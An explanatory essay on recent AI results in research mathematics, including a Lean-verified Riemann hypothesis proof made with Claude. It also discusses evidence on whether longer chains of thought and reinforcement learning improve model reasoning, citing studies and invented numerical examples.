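The October release is unusual because readers can estimate a success rate from it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which means it published results on 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the published results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. The success rate in an earlier announcement was 45%. The difference may be due to the choice of problems.

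For most other results, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the model failed. The unit distance proof came from a test on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of problems solved. After the ten Astra results, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The cost of the solutions is also unclear, because OpenAI put the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, which sounds like a total, but Willison took it as the cost per problem.

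Some companies have disclosed failures. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model's attempts at all ten problems of a research-level challenge in *Our First Proof submissions*. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the failure came out because the attempt had produced a different new result.

Selection matters most when a reliable checker is available. A model that writes a valid proof once in 100 attempts will produce at least one in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, and Lean can identify it. The published proof would be correct even though most of the model's attempts failed. Without a checker, the model or a person has to find the valid proof among hundreds of plausible ones. A failed attempt breaks a rule if the model submits an invalid proof, but not if it says it doesn't know how to proceed. OpenAI hasn't published separate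 figures for these two kinds of failure.

### Borrowed ideas

Many mathematicians are more impressed that these proofs work than by the ideas in them. Scientific American writes that the cycle double cover proof needed few new ideas and got a bit more out of methods that people had already tried. Sutherland expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, because a problem's reputation can keep experts away from it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields medalist Tim Gowers as saying that the unit distance solution used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Arul Shankar disagrees about the unit distance proof, and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

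This dispute is mainly about originality. Someone who multiplies two numbers by the school method follows a rule perfectly but invents nothing. By contrast, Bernhard Riemann proposed one of the most original conjectures in mathematics in 1859, but moved on after a few brief, unsuccessful attempts to prove it.

A theorem holds only under certain conditions, so anyone who combines published results also has to show that the new situation meets those conditions. A model that combined theorems because they often appear together would frequently violate them. No published proof of an open problem exists to show which theorems to combine and how, so the model has to get at least that part right by itself.

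The criticism is relevant to rule-following in one respect, because a mostly borrowed proof may contain only a few new steps, so its length is weak evidence of a long deduction. A model could use what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval" to suggest promising combinations of borrowed steps, and a checker could discard the bad ones. This explanation fits systems that use Lean throughout the search. It fits the olympiad proofs less well, because no outside program discarded the bad combinations.

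### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If true, it would reduce the possible error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ from roughly $x^{7/8}$ to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, the error would fall from a hundred trillion to a hundred million.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He guided the work much more closely than OpenAI's staff did for most of the October results. Quanta Magazine writes that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent ones. Its reporter described months of repeated work with Claude, but the timeline in Alpöge's note covers only the last six weeks, from October 6, when OpenAI published a related result, to November 16.

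The note quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* roughly describes who did what. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero, so $(x-2)^3$ has the zero 2 with multiplicity three. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified case and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes of length $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ links. Alpöge wrote that from there Claude "far outpaced me".

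He released only the Lean code, because a draft in ordinary language had grown to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code fills 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

Nobody has to read all this to know that the theorem is true. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks:

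- The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement, with no altered definitions.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

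The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself, which Aaronson notes have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his tests with Claude Code, so a language model partly automated much of this checking.

Claude almost certainly relied on Lean's error messages while writing the code, as models do in AutoformBench, rather than using Lean only to check the finished proof. Even if Claude had made only one uncorrected error in every 100,000 lemmas, a proof with 819,000 lemmas would have had about a 0.03% chance of being free of errors. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described a similar project, in which a team of Claude agents formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People wrote none of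 the mathematics for that project except the one-line statement of the goal.

The parts of Alpöge's note that others have quoted don't establish whether Lean also helped Claude find the argument. No proof checker supplies an idea like the chain of theta lifts. But turning that idea into a proof required hundreds of thousands of intermediate statements, and Claude may have learned from Lean's rejections which of them were false.

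The Riemann proof is the greatest mathematical achievement on the list, but the olympiad gold of 2025 is better evidence of what a model can deduce without tools. The proof could become the better evidence once a readable version exists. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously, but he says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of it.

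## Whether longer thinking keeps paying

OpenAI let its model work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which makes sense only if the later hours still improve the result. Most evidence on whether longer thinking helps comes from much shorter problems, where researchers can run a model many times with different reasoning budgets and compare its accuracy.

### One long chain or many

A model can use its compute budget on a single long chain of thought, building on and correcting what it has already written. It can also write many separate chains, but then something has to choose among their answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) names two ways to choose, taking a vote and checking each answer.

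Voting among more chains makes the model's most common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. A vote among three chains is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 chains is right 98% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, a vote among 101 chains is right only 2% of the time.

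With a reliable checker, such as Lean or a good test suite, one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of solving the problem within 20 attempts.

A model that needs 5,000 tokens to track a series of shuffles gains nothing from ten separate chains of 500 tokens. Separate chains can, however, run at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a longer chain with a vote among separate chains, using the open model s1.1-32B on 500 competition problems. The longer chain used fewer tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

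### What a straight line costs

Developers usually plot accuracy against the logarithm of the computing used, so that every step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by the same factor. If the result is a straight line with slope $b$, then

$$A = a + b\log_{10} C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = 10^{(A_2 - A_1)/b}$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is compute. The cost ratio depends only on the size of the gain, so each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same amount. Here is an invented example in which ten percentage points always take four times as many tokens, at a price of $10 per million.

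| Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| 50% | 4,000 | $0.04 |
| 60% | 16,000 | $0.16 |
| 70% | 64,000 | $0.64 |
| 80% | 256,000 | $2.56 |
| 90% | 1,024,000 | $10.24 |

The first ten points cost an extra 3 cents per problem, and the last ten cost $7.68. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the two gains look equally easy to achieve.

A line like this can arise simply because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model's chances of solving each problem in a collection in one attempt are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from nearly certain down to one in a million. With $k$ attempts and a checker, it solves most problems on which its chance is above $1/k$. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets it solve about another sixth of the collection. The line must end because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

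The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that these charts make exponentially rising costs look like steady progress. Falling prices offset some of the increase. The research group Epoch AI estimated that year that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task. In the example, even a ninefold drop would let the same budget cover one and a half more rows of the table each year. The saving is smaller if newer models also write more tokens per problem.

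### From o1 to GPT-6

The best-known early curves come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in 2024 and reported that the model improved consistently with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A few weeks earlier, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the best way to use a fixed amount of computing while answering depends on how hard the problem is. Choosing the method by difficulty was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best-rated one. On problems that a small model could solve some of the time, extra thinking could let it outperform a model 14 times its size with the same total computing.

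No single formula describes all these methods. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites a roughly straight line when results are plotted against the number of repeated attempts on a logarithmic axis, but notes that results also depend on problem difficulty and feedback accuracy.

Current models still gain from thinking, though unevenly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, thinking helped Gemini 4 Carbon greatly with simple text procedures and hardly at all with images. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's score against cost per task at different reasoning levels. The curves typically flatten as thinking time increases, and GPT-6 Astra got its best result on the benchmark's games at a reasoning level slightly below the maximum.

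The game results also suggest that longer thinking helps mainly with discovering the rules, and much less with applying them. Once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person does. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more, even in games they could solve.

For research mathematics, the closest thing to such a curve is OpenAI's measurement of success rates on the unit distance problem. A model had already solved that problem, so the measurement is weak evidence about open problems in general. On other problems in the same Erdős collection, the success rate might stay at zero however long a model thinks.

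### The best length for a chain

For a given problem, accuracy often rises at first as the chain of thought gets longer, then falls. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found this inverted U in real models and in controlled experiments. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a model splits a task of size $T$ into $N$ written steps. Every step carries a fixed risk $\varepsilon$ of a slip, plus a risk that grows with the square of the work the step contains. If all risks are small, the total is about

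$$N\left(\varepsilon + c\,\frac{T^2}{N^2}\right) = N\varepsilon + \frac{cT^2}{N}, \qquad N_{\text{best}} = T\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$$

Each step contains too much work if there are too few, and errors add up if there are too many. A task twice as large needs twice as many steps, while a model that handles large steps better has a smaller $c$ and needs fewer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the prediction that stronger models need fewer steps from a more general theory. It also notes that a mixed set of competition problems has no single best length.

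Reasoning models write long chains for a different reason. Much of the text checks earlier work or starts again. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied how the length of R1's chains relates to accuracy. They had R1 write 50 chains for each of 30 problems from AIME 2024. They also had it multiply pairs of numbers of various lengths, with 40 pairs per length and six chains per pair. They sorted the chains for each task into five groups by length.

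R1 was always right for numbers of up to six digits, however much it wrote, and almost always wrong for numbers of more than twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy rose as R1 wrote more, peaked, and then dropped considerably. Many of the AIME problems showed a similar pattern. On grade-school problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and cutting it off at about half of that reduced accuracy only slightly.

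R1 ended these chains itself, so the decline doesn't prove that the extra text caused the errors. A model that makes a mistake may keep writing because it is stuck. Marjanović and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that R1 finds the right answer and then rejects it. They say their results are not evidence against longer thinking on problems that short chains can't solve.

The same caution applies to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025). On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest of several chains for the same question was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. The longest was right less often than a random one, by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. A developer can use this without knowing the cause, by starting several chains at once and taking the answer from the first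 to finish.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved only some of the time. Accuracy on easy questions stayed high at nearly every length, while accuracy on the hardest ones stayed low. Models also write too much on simple problems and too little on hard ones, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

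### Two pieces of fruit

To test whether extra thinking itself causes errors, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking while keeping the question the same. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1. They looked for tasks on which more thinking would make answers worse.

One task begins with "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have, with irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code in between. The answer is always 2. Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematical version and improved with more thinking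 on the code version.

Another version imitates the birthday paradox. It gives the probability that two of the people "in a room" share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 recognized the paradox, tried to apply its solution and did worse with larger reasoning budgets. Adding more irrelevant text to the question generally raised accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognize. This is some of the best evidence for Kambhampati's view of reasoning models, since the extra text they generated led them to the solution of a similar problem instead of the one they were given.

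In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With a larger thinking budget and no examples, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding a few examples with the true grades largely fixed this.

The results were less consistent on logic puzzles, where the model has to work out from a list of clues which person has which job, pet and so on. When the models chose how long to think, longer chains went with lower accuracy for Opus 4, o3 and R1. When Gema and colleagues set the thinking budget, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's results were mostly noisy. Only R1's accuracy clearly declined in both setups. The difference suggests that part of the decline in the first setup came from the models writing more when they were having difficulty.

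Gema and colleagues found no such harm from longer thinking on four standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not fail in the same ways. The study shows that more thinking can cause errors, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Less checking after a page of Shakespeare

A model may also fail to use its thinking budget. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and a set of hard science questions. Some prompts contained only the problem. Others added a long passage of Shakespeare before it, a second, unrelated problem, or an earlier exchange about another problem.

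All five models wrote less reasoning when text from Shakespeare preceded the problem. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cut its reasoning only slightly, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. It made the largest cut, 74%, on science questions that followed an earlier exchange, but its accuracy there fell by less than one point. Much of the reasoning it normally wrote for those questions evidently made no difference to the answer.

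With the Shakespeare passage in the prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 12% fewer tokens and wrote 36% less after that point. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning chains and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came before the problem. With the irrelevant tokens, it also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

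Irrelevant text should have no effect on a rule for solving the problem. Here it had only a small effect on how the model reached its first answer, but it made the model less likely to check its work afterwards. In a system that makes occasional slips, skipping checks is enough to lower accuracy, especially on hard problems, where Rodionov and colleagues found most of the loss.

### New abilities or better odds

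Reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. It covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

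An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 11% to 40%. Within 256 attempts, though, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 23% of them right within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. Of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one valid chain. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass many tests.

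Later studies examined the gain more closely. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models with the reasoning models they started from and split the gain into three parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \text{finishing} + \text{reliability} + \text{reach}$$

Finishing means answering before the tokens run out. Reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach counts newly solved problems, meaning those the starting model got wrong in all eight completed attempts, minus the reverse cases. With budgets of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could close much of that gap with more tokens. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points, even though a problem can easily count as new when the starting model has only eight attempts.

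In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a base model with 4 billion weights wrote the solutions, but a trained version supplied the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on AIME problems. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Since the base model wrote about 96% of the text, it could evidently carry out most of the steps. The trained model contributed decisions about what to do next, though each decision affected the rest of the solution.

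Other researchers have tried to show that reinforcement learning can do more. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out why the usual method has trouble with the hardest problems. It scores each attempt relative to the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues added solutions from a stronger model for 20 hard problems in each round of training. Success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But Yue and colleagues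 had already found that learning from a stronger model can add abilities, so the gain is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

The results for agents that search for information are more favorable but still limited. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used questions in which the first search result determines the second search. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model solved. The paper calls this a genuine expansion, but a split of five to one could easily be chance. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. The base model could still overtake the trained agent at a few hundred attempts, as base models did in Yue's experiments.

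Training can teach models to apply known steps in longer sequences, which is the ability most relevant to rule-following. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% when trained on single problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the chains a model could solve from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model gained nothing from the training, although it could solve each part separately.

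On long problems, improving a model's odds of success is almost the same as giving it a new ability. Suppose training raises accuracy per step from 90% to 99%. On a 200-step problem, the chance of success rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. The base model could in principle already solve the problem, but in practice nobody would ever see it do so, and without a checker nobody could pick out the one valid attempt. The experiments with hundreds of attempts mostly use competition problems, which are too short to show this effect fully. They also use fairly small open models, since outsiders can't run the base models behind GPT-6 or Claude.

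### Short tests and long tasks

This arithmetic is also the main reply to the argument about cost. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al.) argues that a curve that flattens on a benchmark of short problems can hide large gains on long ones. Each row of the table below halves the error rate per step. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

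| Accuracy per step | Score on 20-step problems | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 90% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 95% | 277 steps |
| 99.875% | 98% | 554 steps |

The gains on the benchmark shrink from about 9 points to 2, but the length that the model can handle doubles every time.

Something similar may be happening on ARC Prize's tests. In September 2026, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% and GPT-6 at 98.5% on the short puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, which take many moves, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% and GPT-6 scored 99.95%. The games also require exploration, and scores on them depend heavily on the harness, so length is only one possible reason for the wider gap.

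Whether a longer task justifies the extra thinking depends on how useful the work is when half-finished. If each halving of the error rate takes four times as much thinking per step, completing a task twice as long with the same reliability takes eight times as much thinking. That is wasteful if someone could split the task in two and check the work in between. It may be justified for a proof, because a proof with an error in the middle may be useless. For mechanical steps, a program usually needs less computation than a model that thinks longer or splits the task.

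The reply holds only if longer thinking lowers the error rate per step. Many benchmark gains come instead from trying several approaches to a problem until one works, which doesn't make the model better at carrying out a procedure with a thousand steps.

### What a flat curve can show about rules

A procedure with a fixed number of steps takes a limited amount of text to write out. Once a model has room for every step, more room shouldn't help, so the accuracy of a model that follows the rule should stay flat near 100%. R1's perfect results on numbers of up to six digits fit this.

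If accuracy stops rising well below 100% as the model thinks longer, the model may not have learned the rule, but it may also be misreading the question or failing to catch its own slips. If each pass over the work found and fixed 90% of the remaining errors, two passes would leave 1% of them and three would leave 0.1%, so a little more thinking would help a lot. But if the second pass misses the same errors as the first, accuracy stays flat even though the model has learned the rule.

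A rising curve is also ambiguous, because a model that guesses will keep improving with more attempts if a checker picks out the right guesses. Researchers could distinguish guessing from working through a procedure in writing by using problems with a known number of steps. For example, listing the 1,023 moves for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10,000 tokens. A model that works through the procedure should fail with 5,000 tokens and have a good chance with 20,000, and the threshold should double with every extra disk. Benchmarks that mix problems of many lengths hide these thresholds, because the combined results form a smooth curve.

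A procedure also determines when to stop. Someone multiplying two nine-digit numbers on paper stops after the last column, and may check the result once. R1's longest reasoning chains for such numbers were wrong more often than its medium-length ones, so in those runs it was probably not just working through the columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes far more than its competitors and multiplies long numbers better, so length alone was probably not the problem.
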